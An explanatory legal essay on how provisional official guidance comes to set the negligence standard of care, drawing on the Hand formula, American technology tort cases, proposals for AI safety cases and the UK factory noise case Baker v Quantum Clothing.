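# How interim regulatory guidance hardens into a legal standard of care

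## Reasonable care, official guidance and AI safety cases

Interim regulatory guidance is advice that a public body issues as provisional, transitional or due for revision. Guidance, including codes of practice, is not legally binding in itself. But courts, legislatures, insurers and auditors can use it to judge whether a company or professional took enough care, so a text meant as a stopgap may help decide who pays for an accident. The legal claim is usually negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom the defendant owed care. The standard of care is the level of precaution that a court requires of a defendant in the circumstances.

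How interim guidance becomes a legal standard of care is an old question in the law of railroads, medicines and cars. It has recently come up for artificial intelligence because some researchers want frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models) to write safety cases before the rules and methods for them are settled. In a safety case, a company argues step by step, citing its evidence, that the risks of using a system for a particular purpose are acceptably low.

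### What a claimant has to prove

Lawyers usually divide a negligence claim into four or five elements. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) lists them as duty, breach, factual and proximate cause, and injury. The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it by taking too little care. The injury must not have happened without the breach, and it must not be too remote or unforeseeable a result of it. The law must also recognize the kind of injury, typically bodily harm or damage to property. A driver who runs a red light without hitting anyone may get a ticket but can't be sued for negligence. The claimant has to show that each element is more likely true than not. Courts define duty so broadly that defendants seldom contest it, and guidance matters mainly in deciding whether there was a breach.

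Courts judge breach by an objective standard. The classic authority is *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an 1837 English case reprinted in Open Casebook's *The Modern Negligence Standard*. A farmer built a haystack near his neighbor's cottages, heard warnings for five weeks that it might catch fire, and said he would chance it. The haystack caught fire, and the cottages burned down. The farmer's lawyer argued that he should not be liable if he had honestly used his best judgment, however poor. Chief Justice Tindal rejected this argument because such a rule would vary with every defendant, and he held the farmer to the caution of a man of ordinary prudence.

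In the United States, a jury ordinarily decides what a prudent person would have done, while the judge rules on the law and on what evidence the jury may hear. In England, judges now decide nearly all such cases alone. Either way, people with no training in the relevant field must settle a technical question after the accident, when the danger looks obvious. Official guidance is attractive because experts with no stake in the case wrote it before the accident.

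### The Hand formula

The best-known attempt to define how much care is enough comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. In January 1944, a barge carrying flour, the *Anna C*, broke loose in New York Harbor after a tug's crew had adjusted its mooring lines. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it, and it sank. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but the man in charge of it had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier, and nobody noticed the leak.

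Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was at fault for his absence. He wrote that the owner's duty depends on the probability *P* that the barge will break away, the gravity *L* of the resulting injury, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is liable if

B < P × L.

If a factory has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a fire that would do $10 million of damage, the expected loss, *P* times *L*, is $10,000 a year. Reasonable care then requires a sprinkler system that would remove the whole risk for $8,000 a year, but not one that costs $12,000 a year.

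Hand offered the algebra only as a possible way to clarify the idea, and he put no figures into it. He stressed that the danger changes with the weather and the crowding of the harbor, and that a barge's keeper should not have to stay aboard all the time. He ruled only that, on those docks in wartime traffic, it was fair to require the keeper to be aboard during daylight working hours unless he had an excuse. The owner therefore bore a third of the damage from the sinking. Few litigants can estimate *P* and *L* reliably, and a regulator's published view of which precautions are worth their cost can fill that gap.

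### How a published text enters a claim

Guidance can enter the standard of care as evidence of custom, meaning what most firms in a trade do. Hand also wrote the leading opinion on custom, the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale off New Jersey sank the last barge in each tow. The evening before, the weather bureau had broadcast a forecast of strong winds, but the two tugs missed it because their radio sets, which belonged to the captains personally, did not work. Four other tows had already taken shelter because of a milder forecast that morning.

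Only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with receivers, so the owner could say he had followed the trade's practice, but Hand still held him liable. He agreed that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices, and courts must in the end decide what care requires. This famous passage went further than the facts required, because Hand also found no settled custom. Some tugs had receivers and some did not. He also gave no weight to a federal statute on ships' radios, since it required a transmitter for calling for help, which had nothing to do with receiving weather forecasts.

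Most guidance is treated the same way. American lawyers often start from the Restatements, summaries of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars. *What Does Law Have to Do With It?* (Kritchevsky, 2018) points out that a comment in the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010) classes government agencies' recommendations with custom. A jury may therefore weigh an agency's advice with the other evidence or disregard it.

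Custom counts for more in the professions, where courts generally hold a doctor or a lawyer to the profession's established practice without asking whether that practice is reasonable. A text that changes what doctors do can therefore change what the law requires of them, even if no court has endorsed the text. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) gives the example of X-rays. Many doctors were wary of them after their discovery in 1895, but courts began admitting X-ray pictures as evidence within two years. Surgeons were soon advised to take one in every difficult case, if only for their own protection, and X-rays became standard practice.

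Guidance can also show what people knew and when. A warning that an agency published before an accident makes it hard for a manufacturer to call the danger unforeseeable, and an agency's recommendation of a device is evidence that the device was available. Guidance can be used in these ways even if it was not binding or final. But advice published after the accident is weak evidence of what the defendant should have known before it.

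The American rule of negligence per se gives a text much more force. Under the *Restatement (3d) on Torts*, a person who violates a statute without excuse is negligent if the statute was meant to prevent that type of accident and to protect people like the victim. Kritchevsky gives the example of a child who drowns in a hotel's unfenced pool. If a law required a fence, the judge tells the jury that the law sets the standard, and the jurors decide only whether the hotel broke it and whether the breach caused the death. If a fence was only customary or recommended by a trade body, the jurors must decide for themselves whether a careful hotel would have built one. The Restatement excuses some violations, including those where the person reasonably tried to comply, the requirement was presented confusingly, or obeying would have been more dangerous than disobeying.

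Most states apply negligence per se to administrative regulations as well as statutes. Guidance falls outside the rule because no lawmaker has made it compulsory, but that can easily change. Courts have extended the rule to private standards that a legislative body has ratified, and an agency can later turn its advice into a regulation. Hurwitz and Lu observe that courts more readily take the standard of care from a concrete command, such as to use headlights at night, than from a general duty to keep a workplace safe.

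### Why compliance is usually only a floor

Following the official text seldom settles the case for a defendant. In 1892 the US Supreme Court held that a railroad could be negligent at a crossing even if it had taken every precaution the statute required, because no legislature could decide in advance what care every future case would need. *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes* (Geistfeld, 2014) traces the modern rule to that decision. Section 288C of the second Restatement of Torts, from 1965, provides that compliance with a statute or regulation does not prevent a finding of negligence where a reasonable person would have done more. Section 4 of the Restatement on products liability, from 1998, lets a jury consider compliance but does not make it conclusive. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practitioners, describes this rule as current American law.

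A regulation is usually called a floor, the least the law accepts. A ceiling is the most it can require. Geistfeld uses Hand's terms to explain that regulation is a floor because a regulator often considers only some of the risks that a court must count. Suppose that of the factory's $10,000 in expected yearly loss, $4,000 falls on its workers and $6,000 on its neighbors. A workplace regulator, responsible only for workers' safety, requires a $3,000 alarm that gets them out in time. It reasonably does not require the $8,000 sprinkler, which costs twice the expected harm to workers. A court must count the neighbors' losses too. The sprinkler costs $5,000 more than the alarm and removes another $6,000 of expected loss, so the factory may be negligent even though it obeyed the regulation.

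Compliance can be a complete defense where the regulator has already weighed everything the court would weigh. Geistfeld argues that if the regulator considered the full $10,000 of risk and rejected a $12,000 sprinkler as too expensive, a court should defer and dismiss the claim. But the factory loses that defense if the sprinkler's price drops to $9,000, someone invents a cheaper device, or researchers discover another $3,000 of risk.

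The 1998 Restatement reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. It says a court may occasionally treat compliance with a standard as conclusive if the standard is recent, addresses the specific issue in the case, and was produced through a full, fair and thorough process that drew on expertise. Interim guidance fits these conditions badly because it is often issued without a thorough process and is no longer recent by the time experience has tested it.

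Critics have long called the rule lopsided, since breaking a regulation can prove negligence but obeying it does little to disprove it. A 1991 study for the American Law Institute urged courts to give compliance more weight, arguing that regulators see the whole field while a jury sees one injured person. Geistfeld replies that courts sensibly presume that an agency has seldom settled the entire safety question, and that a defendant may prove otherwise. He cites the Food and Drug Administration, where a subcommittee reported in 2007 that scientific weaknesses left the agency unable to meet its responsibilities. His reply is persuasive for thinly staffed agencies and broad rules, but it would be weaker for a narrow rule that an agency had spent years on.

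A few states are stricter still. In December 2023 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court (2023) affirmed a judgment, holding that evidence of compliance with industry and government standards is inadmissible in strict liability product cases, where the claimant need not prove carelessness. Wittlin, in *Evidence of Compliance*, describes the state as part of a decided minority and complains that courts often explain their reasons poorly on this question.

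A legislature usually has to act to make a minimum standard the most that the law requires. It can create a rebuttable presumption, which is a conclusion the court must draw unless the other side proves otherwise. Colorado has one for products that comply with federal or state safety rules. A legislature can also create an affirmative defense, which the defendant must raise and prove. A safe harbor is any rule that protects a party from some or all liability if the party meets stated conditions.

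Preemption goes furthest, because it means that federal law displaces state law, including state damages claims. It applies when Congress says so expressly, when state law conflicts with federal law, or when Congress has closed a whole field to the states. Defendants prefer it to a compliance defense because a court that finds a claim preempted has no discretion to let it proceed, however careless the defendant was. Courts are reluctant to infer preemption, and Hurwitz and Lu stress that detailed regulation alone is not enough to establish it.

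### Safety cases and provisional rules for AI

Safety cases came out of industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where safety had traditionally meant following specific design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that such rules let companies tick off requirements without ever examining whether the whole plant was safe. The alternative was to make the company argue the point. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and sketch an example for an AI model:

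- The objective is that the model must have less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more.
- The argument is that the model is not capable enough to do such harm, even if it tried.
- The evidence consists of capability tests, reports from outside testers who attacked the model, and forecasts of how far later improvements could take it.
- The scope covers release through an online service, with an allowance for about a year of expected improvement. Once the model outgrows the allowance, the developer must write a new case.

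The argument in this sketch suits a weak model. The developer of a more dangerous model would have to show that its safeguards work or that the model will not use its abilities to cause catastrophic harm.

A requirement to present a safety case is goal-based, meaning that the regulator names the outcome and the developer chooses how to reach it and prove it. A prescriptive requirement names the means, such as a particular test or training technique. Prescriptive rules are easier to check, cheaper to obey and more consistent across companies. They also go out of date, and Buhl and colleagues worry about "rule lock-in", where established rules change so slowly that they preserve poor practice. Goal-based regulation avoids some of this problem but depends heavily on the reviewer's judgment. Skeptics say that a bad safety case can pass review and create false confidence. There is little evidence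 that safety cases reduce accidents, although most practitioners think they work.

Buhl and colleagues concede that methods for AI safety cases are immature and that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of much more capable systems, but they want developers to start anyway. A regulator could first require developers to submit safety cases for information only, with no power to punish a developer or block a release. Its staff would learn to review safety cases and see what the best companies do, and could write better rules later. The regulator would seek stronger powers only if evidence of serious risk appeared. Waiting for a mature method would mean losing that experience, and setting detailed rules now would risk locking in bad ones. However, Buhl and colleagues also suggest that regulators could use safety cases retrospectively to judge whether a developer had been negligent in releasing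 a model, so a document that a developer wrote as practice could become evidence against it.

Hurwitz and Lu, who surveyed a sample of reported American decisions on technology and standards, expect courts to treat such early expectations as little more than evidence. Standards for railroads and cars settled after decades of accidents and lawsuits, whereas AI standards are arriving before engineers agree on the risks. Custom has authority because it reflects accumulated experience, and a new text has hardly any behind it. Choi, writing when a White House order had federal agencies drafting AI standards, thought that useful standards could help to prove carelessness or even support negligence per se. But he found the early efforts too vague for that, since the government's main risk framework left the choice of measures and thresholds to "human judgment".

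### Hardening and freezing

Provisional guidance can harden or freeze. It hardens when it comes to decide legal or commercial outcomes, although its issuer did not write it to do so. A jury may find a company careless for ignoring it, a legislature may offer a defense to those who follow it, or an insurer may refuse cover to those who do not. Guidance freezes when people keep using one version after the issuer has revised it, or was due to. Guidance can harden without freezing, as when a contract requires the parties to follow a code "as amended from time to time". If a company keeps an old edition in its staff manual but that edition decides no legal or commercial outcome, the guidance has frozen without hardening.

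The combination does the most damage because liability then continues to depend on a superseded text. Courts can refuse to defer to an outdated standard, and the Restatement excuses violations of obsolete statutes that nobody enforces any longer. But those doctrines apply only in a lawsuit, and only if someone argues the point. They do not change a policy form, an audit checklist or a statute that cites an edition by its year. A regulator can put an expiry date on its own guidance, but it cannot amend other people's documents that copy it.

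## What 107 American technology cases show

Hurwitz and Lu base their prediction about AI on 107 American decisions about older technologies. They searched Westlaw, a legal database, for phrases such as "industry standard" near "liability", and for the names of bodies that write technical standards. They read the results and kept the decisions that seriously discussed how a standard bore on the case. Most of those they describe concern physical equipment, such as ladders, forklifts, bicycle helmets and power lines. They count agency regulations, the specifications of private engineering bodies, companies' internal rules and trade custom as standards. Almost none of these standards was provisional, so the survey applies to interim guidance mostly by analogy.

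Their main finding is that compliance with a standard is almost never conclusive, and that breach of one is rarely enough by itself to make a defendant liable. They warn that the sample is not comprehensive, is too small for statistical analysis and mixes states with different rules. They give no count of how often a standard helped the side that relied on it, so "almost never" is their reading of the cases, not a measured rate.

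After summarizing the cases and outlining the main parts of the article, Hurwitz and Lu had ChatGPT 5.2 Pro look for further patterns and write a first draft, which they revised. At one point they told it that at least one of its citations was wrong and asked it to find an example. Some errors remain, including a footnote that cites a Michigan decision, *Estate of Hicks v. Church Ins. Co.*, which appears to combine two cases cited elsewhere in the article, one from Pennsylvania and one from a federal court in New York. The main finding doesn't depend on any single citation and is consistent with the Restatements, but a reader who wants to rely on a particular case should check the opinion.

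### Purpose, author and fit

A party usually offers a standard as a benchmark for whether the defendant was careless or the product defective, but it can also use one to check a company's claims to its customers. In *Herrera v. Sherrill* (2023), a federal judge in Maryland allowed expert testimony that the defendant had advertised that it complied with a private standard without testing whether it did. The advertising made the standard relevant even though the company had been free not to follow it.

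Who issues a standard also matters. *Saunders v. Consumers Energy* (2022), a maritime negligence case against a Michigan electric utility, involved a national electrical code, the utility's internal standards and a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. The court treated the code and the internal standards only as evidence of negligence. Violating the permit counted toward negligence per se because the permit was issued under a federal statute.

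A private text can acquire legal force if an agency adopts it. Michigan has a rebuttable presumption that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met a relevant federal agency's standard. In *Mutual Insurance v. Royal Appliance* (2004), a federal appeals court applied the presumption to standards written by a private testing body because the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had adopted them. Texas has a similar presumption for vehicles, but in *Toyota v. Reavis* (2021) the claimants rebutted it with evidence that at least one federal standard was inadequate to protect the public. Compliance came closest to being conclusive in *Taylor v. SmithKline*, under a Michigan statute on approved drugs, and in *Geier v. American Honda*, where a federal air bag rule preempted the claim. In all these cases, the extra force came from a statute or a federal regulation.

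Even an authoritative standard may not apply to the defendant. OSHA's rules bind employers, yet injured workers often cite them against the manufacturers of machines. In *Almonte v. Averna* (2015), a federal judge in New York let an expert rely on a private engineering standard but not on OSHA's rules for guarding machinery, because nobody had shown that those rules reflected what manufacturers did at the time. Other courts have admitted OSHA rules against manufacturers where the rule concerned a safety feature of the product itself. Hurwitz and Lu expect similar disputes about AI, where one company may build a model and another may use it.

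### Standards that came out later

Timing matters especially for interim guidance because its issuer expects to replace it. Hurwitz and Lu rely on two decisions that treat later standards differently.

The first is Irving's opinion in *Fillingane v. Siemens Energy & Automation, Inc.* (2002), from the Mississippi Court of Appeals. A paint store burned in 1993 after a circuit breaker made in 1974 failed to trip. State law required the store's owner and insurers to prove that the manufacturer knew, or should have known, of the defect. Their expert, an electrical engineer, worked backward from a standard dated 1980. He reasoned that work on it must have stopped by mid-1978 and that engineers revised such standards every five years, so the industry probably knew about the problem in 1973. He admitted that he could not be certain. The owner and insurers then produced a 1975 edition at about noon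 on the last day of the trial.

The trial judge excluded both the expert's opinion and the 1975 edition, and the appeals court agreed. Hurwitz and Lu cite the case for the principle that a standard published in 1975 does not prove what the industry knew in 1974. The principle is sensible, but the case is weaker authority for it than the survey suggests. Irving stated it only as a final remark, after ruling that the claimants had disclosed the edition too late. He also observed that the expert could have qualified to testify by studying the standards of the period.

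A later standard helped the claimants in *Sappington v. Skyjack, Inc.* (2008), an opinion by Bye. A carpenter working on a parking garage in Kansas City died when the rear wheels of his scissor lift dropped into a hole and the lift tipped over. The lift, which Skyjack built in 1995, met the 1990 industry standard. Skyjack's next model, from 1997, had bars that dropped down to steady it. A new standard in 1999 required a fully raised lift to stay upright when driven at full speed into a hole four inches deep.

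The trial judge excluded the family's experts, partly because nobody in 1995 could have followed a standard that was not issued until 1999. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that ruling and sent the case back. Judge Bye agreed that the 1999 standard could not show the state of the art in 1995, but he allowed the family to use it to help show that a steadier lift had been feasible. The family also had evidence that a competitor had fitted similar protection in 1987 and that Skyjack's internal memos had discussed the need for it from January 1995. Skyjack's compliance with the 1990 standard would matter only if the law gave the company a state-of-the-art defense.

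A claimant could therefore use the revised guidance against a company that followed the interim version. The revision could help prove that a safer option existed at the time, which may be enough to get a strict liability claim to a jury. In a negligence case, the claimant would also need evidence that a careful company would have taken that option then.

### Product defects

Courts disagree more about standards in product defect claims. Under the 1998 Restatement on products liability, a product that violates an applicable safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks that the rule addresses. Compliance does not conclusively show that a product is free of defects. This section of the Restatement does not mention guidance.

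The Pennsylvania decision that keeps compliance evidence from juries is Mundy's lead opinion in *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (2023). A worker fell when the platform of a six-foot scaffold collapsed, and he argued that a user could accidentally turn the pins that held the platform in place. He dropped his negligence claim at trial, leaving only strict liability. The judge excluded testimony from the manufacturer's expert that the design met OSHA's regulations and the standards of the American National Standards Institute, a private body. When the jurors asked during deliberations whether OSHA inspects every product on the market, the judge told them not to consider OSHA at all. The defense lawyers covered the certification stickers on a sample scaffold before the jurors examined it. The jury awarded $2.5 million.

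The worker relied on the risk-utility test, which asks whether the danger of a design outweighs the burden of making it safer. Justice Mundy reasoned that compliance shows only that some organization would approve of the product, and draws attention to how careful the manufacturer was. That care is irrelevant in Pennsylvania, where strict liability can apply even to a seller who took "all possible care". But she distinguished compliance from the physical features that make a product compliant, and a manufacturer can presumably still describe those features to the jury.

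Her reasoning is consistent, but it leaves jurors with little besides the testimony of paid experts when they must weigh danger against cost. The question about OSHA suggests that this jury wanted an independent opinion. California's Supreme Court took a middle position in *Kim v. Toyota* (2018). It allowed evidence of industry custom on whether a safer design was feasible and what it would cost, but not as proof that the manufacturer had been careful.

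The Pennsylvania rule is also less secure than it looks, because only three of the six justices joined Mundy's opinion. A fourth justice voted to affirm but thought the record inadequate to settle the question, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Pennsylvania Stays in a Minority of Two States in Prohibiting Evidence*. The other two dissented. The manufacturer counted at least forty-five states that admit such evidence.

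Excluding evidence of compliance with standards does not guarantee that the claimant will win. Bowes's opinion in *McDonnell v. MTD Products, Inc.* (2026) concerned a Pennsylvania man whose foot slid under his lawnmower on wet grass. The trial judge granted his motion to exclude such evidence, but the jury found for the manufacturer after about two hours. He complained on appeal that some of the evidence had reached the jury anyway, but the appeals court affirmed.

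### Expert evidence and jury instructions

Hurwitz and Lu were most surprised by how often the parties fought over whether the jury should hear about a standard at all. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the judge to screen expert testimony for relevance and reliability. Rule 403 lets the judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. Official-looking standards pose that danger because jurors may mistake them for the law.

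Judges use the first rule against experts who mention a standard but never apply it. In *Jackson v. E-Z-GO* (2018), a federal judge in Kentucky excluded testimony about warnings from an expert who had treated a safety standard this way. An expert who cites no standard can often still testify, and the other side can raise the omission in cross-examination. In *Whyte v. Stanley Works*, an Ohio case, the defendant wanted to use a standard on hammers to argue that it could not have foreseen the user's conduct. The court excluded the standard because it might have misled jurors into thinking that it legally bound the user.

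A judge who admits a standard into evidence can tell the jury how to treat it. In *Bhoodai v. Employers Assurance* (2022), a federal judge in Georgia admitted standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), finding them trustworthy partly because of how ISO develops them. But the judge would not instruct jurors that violating a standard was automatically a breach of duty. They were to treat the standards as one factor among several.

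These controls work in theory, but a juror can hear that a standard is only one factor and still decide the case on it. Because juries seldom give reasons, the survey can't show how much weight jurors gave a standard, only that judges refuse to call it conclusive.

### What the reported decisions leave out

The survey also misses disputes that never produced a written decision. A company that plainly broke a well-known standard has good reason to settle if someone was hurt, while a person injured despite a company's plain compliance may struggle to find a lawyer willing to sue. Judges will therefore tend to decide cases where the standard left room for argument, which could make standards look less decisive in the survey than they are.

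The way Hurwitz and Lu chose their cases may add to the problem, because a judge has little reason to discuss a standard at length if both sides accept it. Their selection also left out cases where a standard made no difference, so the net bias is hard to estimate. Hurwitz and Lu acknowledge that a fuller study would include unreported cases. They also expect early settlements, such as those reported in January 2026 in suits over Character.AI's chatbots, to slow the growth of precedent on AI.

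Court decisions also reveal little about how companies behave before anyone sues. A manufacturer whose lawyer says that compliance is only "some evidence" of care may still comply, since that is often cheaper than defending a departure later. Hurwitz and Lu describe how standards for older technologies spread into contracts, insurance and regulation, until courts presumed that breaching them was careless. They base that account on their history of railroads, cars and medicine, and did not test it on the 107 cases.

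Fryc makes a much stronger claim about AI in *Incentives or Obligations?*, a post for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data policy. The post says that courts "are already using" frameworks like the AI Risk Management Framework to define the standard of care. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published that framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance. In the body of the post, Fryc wrote only that courts "can" use the framework this way.

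Fryc cited no decision in which a court had done so. The post's two cases on the standard of care are *Elledge*, a 2000 decision about a South Carolina school district, and *Cook*, a 2012 decision about a cruise line. Both are older than the framework. The *Cook* court held that advisory guidelines are admissible "while not conclusive", which is close to what Hurwitz and Lu found. The one AI case in the post, a suit against Character.AI, shows only that claimants are treating chatbots as defective products. Fryc also thought that following widely adopted standards could be "dispositive" in most strict liability cases about AI, which goes well beyond both the survey and the Restatement.

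No AI decision has yet been cited to support the claim that courts define care by the NIST framework, but companies that act on the claim could help make it true. Fryc advised companies to adopt recognized frameworks immediately, saying that the legal system already treats them as the baseline. If enough companies follow this advice, a claimant will be able to show that most of the industry uses the framework, and courts will admit that as evidence of custom.

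## The British factory noise code of 1972

American judges have mostly treated a standard as one piece of evidence among several, but British courts used a non-binding official noise limit to decide whether employers across an industry had taken reasonable care over nearly two decades. The leading authority is the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011). It concerned knitting workers in Derbyshire and Nottinghamshire who blamed factory noise for damage to their hearing. Their employers had kept the noise below the limit in the government's 1972 code of practice. Three of the five judges held that an average employer who did so had taken reasonable care until the end of 1989, although the Code stated that the limit would not protect everyone.

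### A limit that left some risk

Ordinary factory noise damages hearing over years, and nobody can predict which workers will suffer most. The law measures this noise in dB(A), a decibel scale weighted to match the sensitivity of the human ear, and averages it over an eight-hour day. Sound energy doubles with every 3 extra decibels, so a worker at 90 dB(A) receives about three times as much as a worker at 85.

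In 1963 a government committee under the scientist Sir Alan Wilson advised against legislating on industrial noise until researchers knew more. It feared, among other things, that employers would treat minimum standards as sufficient, even where noise below the limit was dangerous. The Ministry of Labour instead published a booklet of advice, *Noise and the Worker*. Better evidence came in 1970, when the researchers Burns and Robinson showed how to predict the share of a workforce that would lose hearing at a given noise level. They suggested a limit no higher than 90 dB(A), but added that the choice depended on how much risk people would accept.

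The Department of Employment published its Code of Practice in 1972 and adopted a limit of 90 dB(A) for eight hours of steady noise. Employers were to survey any place where the noise might exceed the limit, reduce it at source if they could, and otherwise provide ear protectors. They did not have to reduce noise or provide protectors below 90 dB(A), although the Code described its limits as maximum acceptable levels, not desirable ones. It also warned that, because people vary so much, the limits were not "guaranteed to remove all risk" of hearing loss. It gave no estimate of how many workers would be harmed below 90 dB(A), or how badly.

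The Code was interim guidance only in a loose sense. The passages that the judges quoted did not call it temporary or give it an expiry date, but the employment secretary, Robert Carr, introduced it as "the first important step" in preventing deafness at work, and officials expected the limit to fall. In 1975 an official sub-committee found 90 dB(A) "by no means ideal" and wanted the government to reconsider a lower limit at regular intervals. The sub-committee kept the figure for the time being so that limited resources would go first to the workers in most danger.

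Other institutions soon relied on the Code's limit of 90 dB(A). In 1974 ministers wrote it into regulations on woodworking factories and tractor cabs. The 1976 British Standard BS 5330 gave a method for calculating the risk of hearing loss but referred readers to the Code for a limit. Factory inspectors concentrated on places above 90 dB(A), and one who measured 89 at a defendant's factory in 1975 recommended no action. In 1976 a unit at the University of Southampton ran seminars on industrial noise for company lawyers, insurance assessors and safety officers, and the seminar notes used the Code's limit as the criterion of risk.

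Some insurers were more cautious. In a 1977 paper, Commercial Union described 90 dB(A) as a ceiling, not a safe level, and Midland Insurance advised factories to aim for 84 dB(A) or less where practicable.

### The test cases

Judge Inglis tried seven claims against four companies as test cases and gave his decision in February 2007. Six of the claimants could not show that their work had caused any hearing loss. The seventh, Mrs Baker, had started at a factory in Sutton in Ashfield in 1971, when she was fifteen. The judge found that she had probably worked for eighteen years in noise of about 85 dB(A), never more than about a decibel above it. The noise had caused her slight hearing loss and contributed a little to her tinnitus, and he valued the injury at £5,000. Her employer's liabilities had passed to Quantum Clothing, which would have to pay her only if the employer had breached a duty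 to her.

Both sides accepted the test of negligence that Mr Justice Swanwick had set out in *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), often called *Stokes v GKN*. The court asks what a "reasonable and prudent employer" would have done, given what the employer knew or ought to have known:

- An employer may follow a recognized practice that others have long followed without mishap, unless common sense or newer knowledge shows that it is clearly bad.
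- Where knowledge is developing, the employer must keep reasonably up to date and not be too slow to apply it.
- An employer who knows more than average about a risk may have to take more than average precautions.
- The employer must weigh the likelihood and seriousness of injury against the effectiveness, cost and inconvenience of the precautions.

The last point is close to Hand's formula. A court uses the others to decide how much credit to give an employer for following common practice.

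The test is hard to apply to noise because nobody could say that factories had exposed workers to it "without mishap". Mr Justice Mustill dealt with this problem in *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers* (1984), a case about deafness among shipyard workers. He reasoned that an industry may regard some risks as inescapable at a given time, and that an employer is not liable for them until attitudes, knowledge or technology change. He said courts should be slow to blame an employer for "not ploughing a lone furrow". Even so, he held the shipyards negligent from 1963. They had no excuse for ignorance after *Noise and the Worker*, and they had offered their workers no ear protection although usable kinds were on sale. Government advice on noise had therefore helped workers win a case before it protected the knitting companies.

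### When reliance on the Code ended

Judge Inglis did not accept that the knitting companies could plead ignorance, since the Code disclosed a risk below 90 dB(A). But he considered the guidance "official and clear", and thought that expecting employers to ignore it would set too high a standard. Engineers had testified that they and their colleagues gave advice based on the 90 dB(A) limit until well into the 1980s. The judge concluded that an employer who met the limit did not have to ask which of its workers were still at risk.

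Pressure for a lower figure came from Europe. In 1982 the European Commission proposed ear protection from 85 dB(A), but industry objected and the Commission withdrew the draft in 1984. The Council of Ministers adopted a milder directive in May 1986. Employers would have to make ear protectors available above 85 dB(A), and workers would have to wear them above 90. Britain's Health and Safety Commission published proposals to implement the directive in 1987 and took comments until June 1988.

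The judge held that an average employer could rely on the Code until this consultation made the directive's terms generally known. He then allowed two years to organize protection, instruct the workers and persuade them to use it. He gave no exact date for average employers, but the Supreme Court understood him to mean 1 January 1990, when the Noise at Work Regulations 1989 came into force. Mrs Baker therefore lost.

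The Court of Appeal reversed that result in 2009. On negligence, Lady Justice Smith agreed that the Code had protected average employers until 1987, but she allowed them only six to nine months to act, because by then they should have known which workshops were noisy. Her main ground was section 29 of the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to keep workplaces safe "so far as is reasonably practicable". She held that safety is objective and does not change with time. Once BS 5330 appeared in July 1976, an employer could have calculated the risk and seen that ear protectors were worth their cost. She fixed liability from January 1978, to allow time for the calculation and for supplying the protectors, and awarded Mrs Baker two-thirds of the £5,000.

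The Supreme Court restored the trial judge's decision by three to two. Lord Mance, who gave the lead judgment, held that courts must judge safety by the knowledge and standards of the time, so the Factories Act was no stricter than negligence on this point. He also restored the two years allowed for compliance. The Code called for surveys only where noise might exceed the limit, so an employer whose noise levels were below it had no duty to find out which workshops were above 85 dB(A). He conceded there was little evidence about how long an employer needed, but two years was in line with earlier cases and the usual lead time for new safety rules.

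The courts gave these dates for the start of liability for noise between 85 and 90 dB(A):

| Claim and employer | Trial judge, 2007 | Court of Appeal, 2009 | Supreme Court, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence: average employer | 1 January 1990 | January 1988 | 1 January 1990 |
| Negligence: Quantum | 1 January 1990 | Late 1983 | 1 January 1990 |
| Negligence: Courtaulds and Pretty Polly | Start of 1985 | Late 1983 | Start of 1985 |
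| Factories Act | Same as negligence | January 1978 | Same as negligence |

The result was generous to average employers because official guidance protected them until its replacement was generally known and they had been given time to comply. The 1982 draft did not end the protection because it was only a proposal. The time to comply ran until the new regulations took effect, so negligence law never required an average employer to act before the regulations did.

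An employer did not need to have read the Code to benefit from it. Guy Warwick, the smallest defendant, had fewer than 400 workers, and there was no evidence that anyone there had heard of the Code. The Supreme Court still applied the 1990 date to the company.

Lord Dyson, who agreed with Lord Mance on most points, stressed that no rule of law makes a code of practice the standard of care. Following a code will often be a defense, he said, but it might not be if, for example, interested parties lobbied to weaken the code, it covers a field where everyone has long been resigned to the danger, or it has fallen behind science and technology. An employer who knows, or ought to know, that guidance is out of date can no longer rely on it. He found none of these problems with the 1972 Code, which an expert committee had prepared carefully.

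### The employers that knew more

Courtaulds, the parent company of one defendant, and Pretty Polly, a hosiery maker, lost the Code's protection five years earlier than the others. In the first half of 1983, Courtaulds' legal department and medical officer strongly recommended ear protectors for workers exposed to between 85 and 90 dB(A). Courtaulds had also opposed the 1982 draft directive because of its cost, but had not argued that such noise was harmless. Judge Inglis took this as evidence that Courtaulds understood the danger. A company's lobbying against a stricter rule can therefore help to prove what it knew.

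According to an internal Pretty Polly memorandum from December 1982, forty years of exposure carried a 10 percent risk of hearing damage at 85 dB(A) and a 21 percent risk at 90, and a company would have to keep noise below 80 to avoid any risk. The judge found that by the beginning of 1983 both companies understood the risk well enough to need to act, and he gave them the same two years to do so.

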